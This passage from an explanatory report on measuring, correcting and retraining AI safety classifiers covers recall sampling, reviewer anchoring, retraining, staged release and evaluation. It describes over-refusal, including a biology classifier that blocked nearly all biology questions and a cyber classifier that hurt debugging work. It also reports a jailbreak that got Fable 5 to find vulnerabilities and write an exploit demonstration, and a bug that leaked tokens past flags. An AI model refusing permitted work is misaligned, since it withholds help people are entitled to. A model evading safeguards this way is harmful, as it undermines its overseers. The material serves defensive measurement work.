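The estimate of 67% is very uncertain because the estimated number of misses depends on a single text. The 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 13 to 2,770, so recall could be from 27% to 99%, even ignoring the smaller uncertainty about the flagged texts. The recall estimate would have been 100% if the reviewer had overlooked that text, and about 50% if the reviewer had wrongly labelled one more text harmful.

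The required sample grows quickly as misses become rarer. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many random texts people would have to label to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. They would need 865 texts for a rate of 10%, 9,508 for 1% and 95,941 for 0.1%. In the first section's service, where about one unflagged exchange in 9,900 is harmful, reviewers would have to read roughly half of all unflagged exchanges for the same precision.

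Social media companies have the same difficulty estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Meta gives a range for more common violations, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000 for nudity and sexual activity, but can give only an upper limit for very rare ones.

### Sampling by score band

An operator can get a better estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. The operator divides the unflagged texts into bands by score and draws a random sample from each. Each harmful text found then counts for as many texts as it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection:

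estimated misses = Σ (harmful texts found in band × texts in band / texts reviewed in band)

In the same invented service, with a threshold of 0.5, the 2,000 reviews of unflagged texts might be divided like this:

| Score | Texts | Reviewed | Weight of each | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 85,000 | 850 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
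| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 650 | 1,385 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 995,000 | 2,000 | – | 21 | 500 |

The estimated recall is still 67%, but it now depends on 21 harmful texts instead of one. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 760 misses, which corresponds to a recall of 57% to 81%. Without the weights, the operator would calculate a miss rate of 21 in 2,000 and estimate more than 10,000 misses.

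This interval understates how many harmful texts the lowest band could contain. The formula assumes that a band contains no harmful texts if reviewers found none, but after 650 clean reviews there could still be as many as 4,100 misses among 900,000 texts. The narrower interval is justified only if the operator has other reasons to believe that harmful texts rarely score below 0.01. Combining samples over time can provide that evidence. If reviewers read 650 such texts every week and found nothing harmful in 20 weeks, the upper limit would fall to about 210 misses a week, assuming the traffic and the classifier stayed much the same.

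Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the texts into bands of equal size and reviewing a small pilot sample from each. The operator then assigns the remaining reviews in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of texts in the band and p is the share of its pilot sample that reviewers found harmful. Large bands and bands with mixed results therefore get more reviews. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people label the texts and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

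In a test on six Reddit communities, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15–42%. Personal attacks made up 1.5–7% of those communities' visible comments, so this is weak evidence about much rarer harms. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a larger gain for a classifier that finds discussion of wages, a harmless topic. The bank tested the classifier on 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, which reduced the spread of its recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014.

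The texts that OpenAI selected for training in 2022 would be a poor basis for estimating recall. One stream took only the texts with scores closest to 0.5, so most texts could not be selected that way. An operator can instead estimate recall from the random stream, or record every text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Models as first reviewers

Language models can read far more unflagged texts than people can. Pinterest uses one to measure the prevalence of harmful content, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company samples some content more heavily and corrects for this in the estimate, according to *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026). It also has a reference set labelled by subject experts, which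 *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes as the benchmark for comparing models.

A model's labels can agree well with people's and still be too inaccurate for the model to count rare misses by itself. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano matched the human labels on 93% of exchanges from WildGuard's dataset, with a kappa of 0.77. If a model judge wrongly labeled just 1% of harmless texts harmful, it would count about 20 harmless texts as misses, along with the one real miss, among the 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged texts in the example above. The estimated recall would fall from 67% to 9%.

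The operator can avoid this by having people check every text that the judge labels harmful. If the judge labeled 100,000 unflagged texts and caught all the harm, people would get about 50 harmful texts and 1,000 harmless ones to check. They would read 1,050 texts instead of 2,000, and the interval for the classifier's misses would narrow from 13–2,770 to about 370–660. In practice the judge will miss some harm, so the operator also has to estimate the judge's recall. Harmful texts that people found without a model's help are best for this, because the judge and the classifier may miss the same kinds of harm.

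### Reviewers who see the classifier's verdict

Reviewers often work faster if they can see what the classifier flagged and why. But seeing its verdict may also anchor them, pulling their judgement towards the classifier's. They would then confirm some of its mistakes, and retraining on those labels would reinforce the mistakes.

Google tested two designs for such hints with people who review videos for policy violations (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*). One showed a graph of the model's scores along the video's timeline, and the other marked suspicious segments, which reviewers could accept or reject. Two ordinary reviewers and one more experienced reviewer judged each video, and the researchers treated the experienced reviewer's decision as correct.

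On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised reviewers' precision by 9.8% and recall by 1.4%, compared with reviews without hints. Adding the marked segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by 5.6%. Reviewers with the graphs spent 14% less time on violating videos longer than 10 minutes and 20% less on those longer than 30 minutes. The marked segments added 3% to review time, but reviewers labelled 24% more segments per video.

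Deodhar and colleagues found little sign that reviewers relied too much on the hints. Reviewers accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the 40% minimum precision the team had set for the model, which suggests that they weren't approving everything. They were also still looking elsewhere, since 56% of the violating segments they submitted didn't overlap with any hint. These figures don't show whether the hints made reviewers miss violations elsewhere, but the higher recall suggests that any they missed were fewer than the extra ones the hints helped them find.

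The result may not hold for a classifier that is nearly always right. Google's reviewers had to reject most hints, which gave them a constant reason to check. A reviewer who reads thousands of unflagged texts, each marked "harmless", has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful. Missing one harmful text can also change a recall estimate greatly, so hiding the classifier's verdict from reviewers matters most in this kind of review.

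An operator can show reviewers the classifier's verdicts for routine decisions and hide them when the labels will be used to measure the classifier. Google similarly used only labels collected without the marked segments when it tested whether its hint models had improved. Mixing flagged and unflagged texts in one queue stops reviewers from using a text's source to guess the verdict. The operator can also add texts with known labels to measure how much harm reviewers overlook. It can measure anchoring directly by hiding the verdict for a random part of the routine queue and comparing how often reviewers agree with the classifier when they can and can't see its verdict.

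## How corrections become a retrained classifier

An operator needs to know why a classifier made a mistake before correcting the mistake. For example, the classifier might flag a harmless question about vaccines because annotators mislabelled similar questions in the training data. Correcting those labels will probably remove the flag. But if the operator's rule covers all of virology, the classifier followed the rule, and only changing the rule will remove the flag.

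After finding the cause of an error, the operator changes the rule, the data or the threshold. If the classifier needs retraining, engineers write new examples around the error, mix them with older data, retrain, recalibrate the scores and release the new version in stages.

### Sorting errors by cause

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Similar training texts have labels that reviewers reject | Those labels |
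| Unclear rule | Reviewers who apply the same rule disagree | The rule, then every label that depends on it |
| Model mistake | The rule is clear and the training labels follow it, but the score is far off | The training examples |
| Deliberate block | The rule or the safety margin covers the text on purpose | The rule or the margin, if the operator no longer wants the block |

The operator should clarify an unclear rule before relabelling anything, because annotators would otherwise produce more inconsistent labels. Texts that were blocked on purpose should also stay out of the training data. Suppose 70 of 100 complaints about a biology classifier come from virologists whose work the operator deliberately restricts. If engineers added all 100 texts as "harmless", the next classifier would let much of that work through, changing the operator's policy without anyone having decided to.

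Operators also have to decide which missed harm to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4. The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. In Anthropic's example, a model that found the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but every scanner detects that flaw today.

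### From one error to a training set

A single corrected text teaches a classifier very little, and it may teach the wrong thing. For instance, when OpenAI's 2022 classifier wrongly flagged the phrase "all immigrants", adding more hateful examples with the phrase would have strengthened the mistake. Fixing it required near-miss opposites, texts that look like the error but should get the other label, such as "all immigrants must renew their permits by March".

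*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor automated this work for a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm that the model has a gap and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 new texts, half harmful and half harmless, usually split evenly between Chinese and English.

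The harmless half depends on the kind of gap. When the guard model misses a new topic, such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless examples are all about that topic too, and some discourage gambling. If they were about cooking, the model could separate the two halves by topic alone and would then flag any mention of gambling. When attackers disguise familiar requests in a new style, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests rewritten in that style, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the style as harmful. Another 20–30% are harder cases that resemble harmful requests.

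Sangfor's software checks each label against instructions written for that gap, because a general question about harmfulness can't separate such similar texts. It then has the current guard model classify the new examples. On an unfamiliar topic, the model tends to make most of its mistakes in one direction, flagging either nearly everything or almost nothing, so the software shifts the training set towards the label the model gets wrong. Ming and colleagues report that shifting it the other way made the retrained model worse.

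An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps without staff taking over. The retrained model also beat guard models of up to 9 billion parameters on six new threats, but those models had not been trained on them, so the comparison favours Sangfor's. The model also kept its general performance through six rounds of updates, which is a more informative result because losing it is the usual drawback of frequent retraining.

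### Why complaints alone make a classifier worse

User complaints are mostly about false positives, so a training set made from them would have almost nothing but "harmless" labels. With the binary cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the raw output z in proportion to

score − y

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A positive value pushes z down. A harmless text with a score of 0.8 therefore pushes z down with a strength of 0.8, and a harmful text with the same score pushes it up with a strength of 0.2. If all the examples are harmless, every push is downwards.

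If all the corrections are complaints about harmless prompts being flagged, the easiest way for training to satisfy them is to lower the constant that the classifier adds to every z, the value it converts into a score. Suppose a vaccine question has a z of 1 and a request for help with a dangerous pathogen has a z of 1.5. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.82, both above a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the constant by 2 reduces the scores to 0.27 and 0.38. This fixes the error on the vaccine question but also lets the dangerous request through, and the classifier hasn't learned to distinguish the two. Training only on missed harm causes the opposite overcorrection, because every correction then raises scores.

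Retraining only on harmless examples that were wrongly flagged can teach the classifier to lower every score. Adding near-miss opposites, which are similar examples that are harmful, prevents this because lowering their scores would increase the loss. The classifier has to learn some feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate on categories missing from the new examples. A neural network uses many of the same weights for every category, so an update meant for biology may change the scores for fraud. If the training set contains no examples of fraud, the loss won't correct that change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes it in chat models, which can lose some of their safe behaviour after further training on entirely harmless data. Many guard models are language models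 trained in a similar way, so they probably have the same weakness.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in a guard model built from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They updated it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of 1,000,000. This limits how much the update can overwrite what the model has already learned.

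Yang and colleagues' model needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, against 80% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Its F1 varied by only 0.4 points either way during the updates, which suggests that it forgot little. The gap between the two models is weaker evidence about forgetting because they may have started at different levels.

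The method is less suitable for ordinary complaints because the model updates itself only when a prompt looks unlike anything in its training data, and a wrongly flagged vaccine question usually resembles that data. Ming and colleagues make the same objection about new harms phrased in plain language. Sangfor searches for clusters of conversations whose meaning is far from the training data, but it mainly learns of new categories from customers. A bank, for instance, might notice gambling requests that the guard model let through.

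### Mixing, recalibrating and releasing

The common way to protect against forgetting is to mix new examples with old ones. With 4,000 new texts and 16,000 older texts, an average training batch of 50 contains 10 new texts and 40 old ones. If the update starts to raise the loss on fraud, the gradients from the fraud examples counteract it. The older texts should include plenty from rare categories, which a small random sample could miss. They should also include the corrections from earlier rounds, or old mistakes may return.

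A written constitution makes this easier because the operator can generate examples for the old categories again. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers can use the resulting data to train other kinds of classifier, such as probes. A correction can therefore carry over to a classifier with a different design. They say that listing permitted content in the constitution is essential for limiting needless refusals.

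Retraining also changes what the scores mean. If 20% of the old training texts were harmful and 50% of the new ones are, the odds of harm in the training data rise from 0.25 to 1. A well-fitted classifier will multiply its odds by about four for every text, so a text that used to score 0.2 will now score 0.5, even if the classifier has learned nothing new about it. The operator therefore has to refit the temperature and choose new thresholds, using labelled texts and ordinary traffic that weren't in the training set.

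Operators can then release the new classifier in stages, starting with shadow deployment, in which it scores live traffic without acting on it. Next, they can let it act for a small share of users and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong. Anthropic staggered the release of its August 2026 biology classifier by platform. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its own apps and developer platform received the update on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the meantime, the same question could get an answer from Fable 5 in Anthropic's app but be switched to another model on a cloud service, so engineers reading a complaint needed to know which classifier version had produced the flag.

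### July 2026: a stricter cyber classifier

Anthropic had to close a gap in its cybersecurity classifier within weeks of releasing Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

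Anthropic's tests suggested that the gap was minor. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Its later severity scale puts a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools at level 0. The urgency seems to have come mainly from the export controls, since the models were unavailable until the government lifted those controls.

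Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside estimate of that downside. Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 before and after the change. Some of the later answers came from Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model.

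| Test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults, which fits Anthropic's warning about debugging. If the classifier caused the entire 19-point drop, it must have affected at least 19% of those runs. The share would be higher if Opus 4.8 solved some of the tasks it took over. Mercor compared two releases and didn't test the same release with the classifier on and off, so other changes may have contributed. But the almost unchanged result in professional services makes a general decline in the model unlikely.

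The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much better the new classifier was at stopping others. The downside was broader because the behaviour the classifier targeted is close to ordinary programming work.

Anthropic relaxed these safeguards in September when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic also describes the reduction as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the earlier blocks on finding vulnerabilities were correct under the old rules, so the figure doesn't show how much the classifier itself improved.

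The reduction more than undid the July change. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at its June launch, before the stricter classifier existed. They are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

### August 2026: a narrower biology classifier

The biology classifier, by contrast, blocked too much. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Even after the update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

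Most of these blocks were deliberate, since the constitution treated nearly the whole subject as restricted. Adding the complaints to the training data would have introduced labels that contradicted the constitution, so Anthropic first rewrote it to describe harmless uses in detail. After retraining, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work.

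Dual-use research stayed restricted because, according to Anthropic, some medical research closely resembles weapons work. For example, developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and someone with harmful intent could present a dangerous task as such research. The update therefore did little for professional biologists, who may have had the strongest complaints.

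Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways, which could be quite different results. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If, for example, 60 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 40 from restricted research, an 85% cut in the elementary group alone would leave 9 of the 60 and all 40 of the others, so total fallbacks would fall by only 51%.

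If total fallbacks really fell by 85% and the classifier still blocked all the restricted research, that research caused at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch. Either way, the update removed many unnecessary blocks.

Anthropic's two updates also had different starting points. In July it was under strong pressure to block one specific behaviour quickly, and the new classifier also caught similar but harmless work. In August it already wanted to narrow a broad rule, and it spent several weeks describing what to allow. An operator could reduce such false positives while closing an urgent gap by writing harmless examples that closely resemble the blocked behaviour, as Sangfor does, and a day or two may be enough for a small guard model.

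### Corrections without full retraining

Full retraining is often too slow for an urgent error and too expensive for a rare one. *LiSA* (2026) argues that it also works poorly when an operator receives only occasional user reports, because the reports provide too few examples. Operators have several quicker options.

| Correction | Time to take effect | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
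| Edit a run-time policy | Minutes, plus testing | An unclear or outdated rule | Can change verdicts on other texts |
| Add retrieved examples | Minutes, plus review | Repeated errors on similar texts | Helps little with unfamiliar variants |
| Train on a few new cases | Hours to days | A new kind of harm | Forgetting and overcorrection |
| Move a threshold | Almost immediately | Too many errors in one direction | More errors in the other direction |
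| Exempt verified users | Days to weeks per applicant | Work that is harmful only in the wrong hands | Misuse by an approved user or a thief |

Editing a run-time policy works only if the classifier reads the policy with each text. This quickly produces a reasonable classifier, but later improvements are harder. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Each person had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model.

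Instructions generally gave the best filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But precision and recall often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some participants then pasted misclassified comments into their instructions as examples, or wrote instructions that resembled keyword rules. The participants were beginners using older models, so a policy team would probably get further, though policy teams also have trouble describing exactly where the boundary lies.

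Operators can use retrieved examples to correct a classifier's boundary without having to describe it. The operator keeps a library of texts with their correct labels, and software looks up the entries most similar to each new text. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples, each stored with an explanation of its label. To keep the safe part small, its developers grouped similar texts and stored only the most central one from each group. An operator can correct a wrong verdict by adding an entry and undo the correction by deleting it. Neither step changes the model's weights, so the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

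A wrong entry can cause wrong verdicts on every similar text, so the library needs checking too. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides each verdict by a vote among past cases that are similar enough to the new text. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases. Later cases come from live moderation and are held in a separate store until reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample from the batch. The precision of this check depends on the sample size. If reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled labels, the agreement rate for the whole batch could still be anywhere from about 90% to 99%.

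When the policy changes, staff can find the affected cases in the library by searching for keywords and for texts similar to a few examples. This is easier than finding what a retrained model has learned from an outdated rule. The library's main weakness is that it only helps with texts similar to those it already contains. Ming and colleagues argue that stored attacks generalise poorly to new variants, which is why Sangfor retrains its model instead.

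Moving a threshold requires no new examples, but it can't separate a false positive from a correct flag with the same score. Suppose the hypothetical service from the first section raises its threshold, which halves the false positive rate to 0.25% and lowers recall from 90% to 80%. Per million exchanges, false positives fall by about 2,500 and missed harmful exchanges rise by 100, so the operator misses one more harmful exchange for every 25 false positives it avoids. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the change does more harm than good. A threshold change is still useful as a temporary measure while engineers prepare a better fix, because the operator can reverse it immediately.

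### Access for verified users

When a professional and a criminal send the same request, none of these corrections gives a classifier the information to tell them apart, but an operator can get it by checking who the user is. Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers after staff examined whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its data.

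Anthropic has since formalised this. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
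| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter with each level. An individual applying for Defense access must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team access must provide evidence of its testing work, such as an accreditation or a redacted report, and confirm that it runs background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level.

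There are similar programmes for biologists. Anthropic developed one for life scientists with the US government, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company recently expanded both this programme and the one for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing beneficial work.

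Operators block less on verified accounts, so safety depends more on who uses those accounts and how. Someone who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner, so Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and frequent replacement of the keys that programs use to log in. An approved employee can also misuse the model. Operators therefore still need to monitor these accounts.

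Anthropic warns that even after a user is approved, its classifiers may interrupt work that the user's level allows. These errors need to be sorted and used for retraining like any others. Students and hobbyists who can't show professional credentials may remain under the general classifier. As specialists move to separate access, the operator will receive fewer expert complaints about the general classifier and may have to ask specialists to review its mistakes.

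## How to tell whether the retrained classifier is better

A fall in flags alone doesn't show that a retrained classifier is better. If the old classifier raises 10,000 flags in a month and its replacement raises 1,500 on the same traffic, the replacement may be raising fewer false alarms, missing more harm, or both.

| | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,000 | 1,500 | −85% |
| Harmful texts flagged | 500 | 450 | −10% |
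| Harmless texts flagged | 9,500 | 1,050 | −89% |
| Precision | 5% | 30% | +25 points |

The new classifier avoids 8,450 false flags but misses 50 more harmful texts, which is one extra miss for every 169 false flags avoided. It is therefore better if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, but worse if a miss is 200 times as bad.

Ignoring 85% of the old flags at random would reduce flags by the same amount, but the operator would still flag only about 75 of the 500 harmful texts. Flags would also fall if frustrated biologists stopped asking questions. Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology fallbacks without a miss rate, so that figure alone doesn't show that the classifier improved.

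### Tests before release

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | Whether the classifier still catches known harm and old mistakes have returned | New kinds of harm |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Whether the classifier reacts to topic and wording alone | How many users the mistakes affect |
| Fresh random sample of traffic | The current flag rate and precision | Rare missed harm, unless the sample is huge |
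| Old and new verdicts on the same texts | Which verdicts changed, and in which direction | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Results by language, group and category | Declines that the average hides | Small declines in groups with few texts |

A frozen test set is useful only if its texts never enter the training data. Splitting a dataset at random may not be enough, because near-copies of one text can end up in both the training set and the test set. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by people whose attempts had never entered the classifier's training data. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques that they had left out of training.

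A synthetic test set from a single generator could easily overstate recall. To test a commercial safety API, Tuzhykov generated most of the messages with Claude and Gemini and a few with Qwen. The API caught 94% of the harmful messages from Claude and 90% of those from Gemini, but only 19 of 28 (68%) from Qwen, though the Qwen sample is small.

If engineers study the classifier's errors on the frozen set and write new training examples to fix them, the next score on that set will partly reflect that study, even if they never train on the set itself. They therefore need another set that they don't inspect. When the operator changes a rule, some of the frozen labels have to change too. Scoring the old and retrained classifiers under both the old and new labels shows how much of the improvement comes from the new rule.

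Harmless test requests should be hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Tuzhykov's included messages that kept most of a harmful message's wording but left out everything harmful, such as a request for money. The API flagged 5.8% of these, 1.3% of other legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. A test with only everyday messages would have missed these false positives. Messages adapted from harmful ones need checking, because a model classified 38 of Gemini's 71 first attempts as still harmful. Tuzhykov then regenerated them with clearer instructions.

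*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses separate test sets for different kinds of error. The posts come from the social network Bluesky and include 1,000 that its moderation service had labelled and 1,000 from verified organisations, where harm should be rare. Another set contains harmful posts that the service had missed. A test set made only from old flags can't show whether a new classifier catches more than the old one, so an operator also needs harmful texts that the old one missed.

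### Comparing verdicts on the same texts

Suppose engineers run both classifiers on 1,000 labelled texts. Only the old classifier is right on 20 of them, and only the new one is right on 45. McNemar's test ignores the texts on which both are right or both are wrong. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, uses it to compare guard models:

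χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The numbers b and c count the texts that only one of the two classifiers gets right. The result is 25² / 65, or about 9.6. If the classifiers were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Engineers should still run the test separately on harmful and harmless texts, because the 45 gains could all be on harmless texts and the 20 losses all on harmful ones.

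Some decisions change without any retraining. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages to the same version of the API three times, and 3.2% received a different decision in at least one run. Engineers can estimate how many decisions will change by chance by running the old classifier twice on the same messages.

An overall improvement can also hide a decline in one language. In Tuzhykov's test, the API flagged 4.3% of harmless messages written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English. All seven Ukrainian false positives were harmless near-copies of harmful messages. The API flagged none of the 12 near-copies that Tuzhykov had translated from English, so a translated test set could have missed the problem. The counts are small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

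If engineers test 20 groups at the 5% level, they should expect about one to show a significant change by chance. Young's remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes real declines in small groups harder to detect, so engineers may do better to collect more texts from any group that seems to have got worse.

### How much a perfect score proves

A classifier that catches all 3,000 harmful texts in a test set may still miss some harm. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that chance is about 5%. This gives the rule of three, a quick upper limit with 95% confidence:

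highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1%. This limit applies only to harmful texts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets past the classifier.

The same rule applies to false positives. Tuzhykov found none in three categories of English messages, but each category had only about 115 harmless cases, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2% by the slightly more cautious formula Tuzhykov used.

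### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the new classifier runs on real traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Engineers can then measure the new classifier's flag rate and how much computing power it uses, without its mistakes blocking anyone.

The engineers can also measure the change in the number of harmful texts caught without knowing how many there are in total. Suppose that in the first example both classifiers flag the same 1,000 texts, only the old one flags another 9,000, and only the new one flags another 500. Reviewers find 80 harmful texts among the 9,000 and 30 among the 500, so the new classifier catches 50 fewer. The reviewers don't have to read texts that both classifiers flagged or both allowed, although estimating recall still requires a sample of unflagged texts. The engineers can also use the 80 texts that the new classifier missed to work out what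 to fix, for instance if most of them concern the same pathogen.

The old classifier's decisions limit what this test can measure. If the old classifier stops an answer halfway, the new one can't score the rest. Users also don't react to the new classifier's decisions, so nobody rewords a request to get past it.

Operators therefore also need people to attack the new version. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. With an improved method and the same constitution, refusals fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the attacks recorded against the prototype succeeded. The drop in refusals clearly made the system much more usable. The evidence on safety is weaker because the attackers had not tried to defeat the new version.

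Attackers should test the whole system as well as the classifier. One report in the same study seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that retraining would not have fixed. The error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Anthropic's production figures

Anthropic has published two figures for how often its classifiers refuse requests in real traffic, which count different things.

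| | 2025 study | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What Anthropic counted | Refusals added by the classifiers | Queries that the system would have refused |
| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | A month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

In the 2025 study, the increase in false positives of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations. Given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, a difference that an average over all conversations hides.

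Both figures include any harmful requests that the classifiers correctly refused, so neither is a false positive rate. At 0.05%, the 2026 system would refuse 50 of every 100,000 queries. If 40 of the 100,000 were harmful and it caught 36 of them, 14 refusals would be mistakes, and the false positive rate would be 0.014%. If none were harmful, all 50 would be mistakes and the rate would be 0.05%. The flag rate gives an upper limit on false positives, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the system misses.

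Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a fall of 87%. But their own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic in its first week, and the new rate is only about a third lower than that. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two systems guarded different models at different times.

A third kind of figure is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. Anthropic put this at less than 5% for Fable 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A session can contain many queries, so the share of queries that trigger a fallback can be much lower. If every session had 50 queries and none had more than one fallback, a rate of 5% of sessions would equal 0.1% of queries.

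### Comparisons of guard models

Published benchmarks let an operator compare a retrained classifier with other guard models, but a model may score high because it saw the test prompts, or similar ones, in training. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and only 33.8% on 145 new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap between public and new prompts, at 6.5 percentage points.

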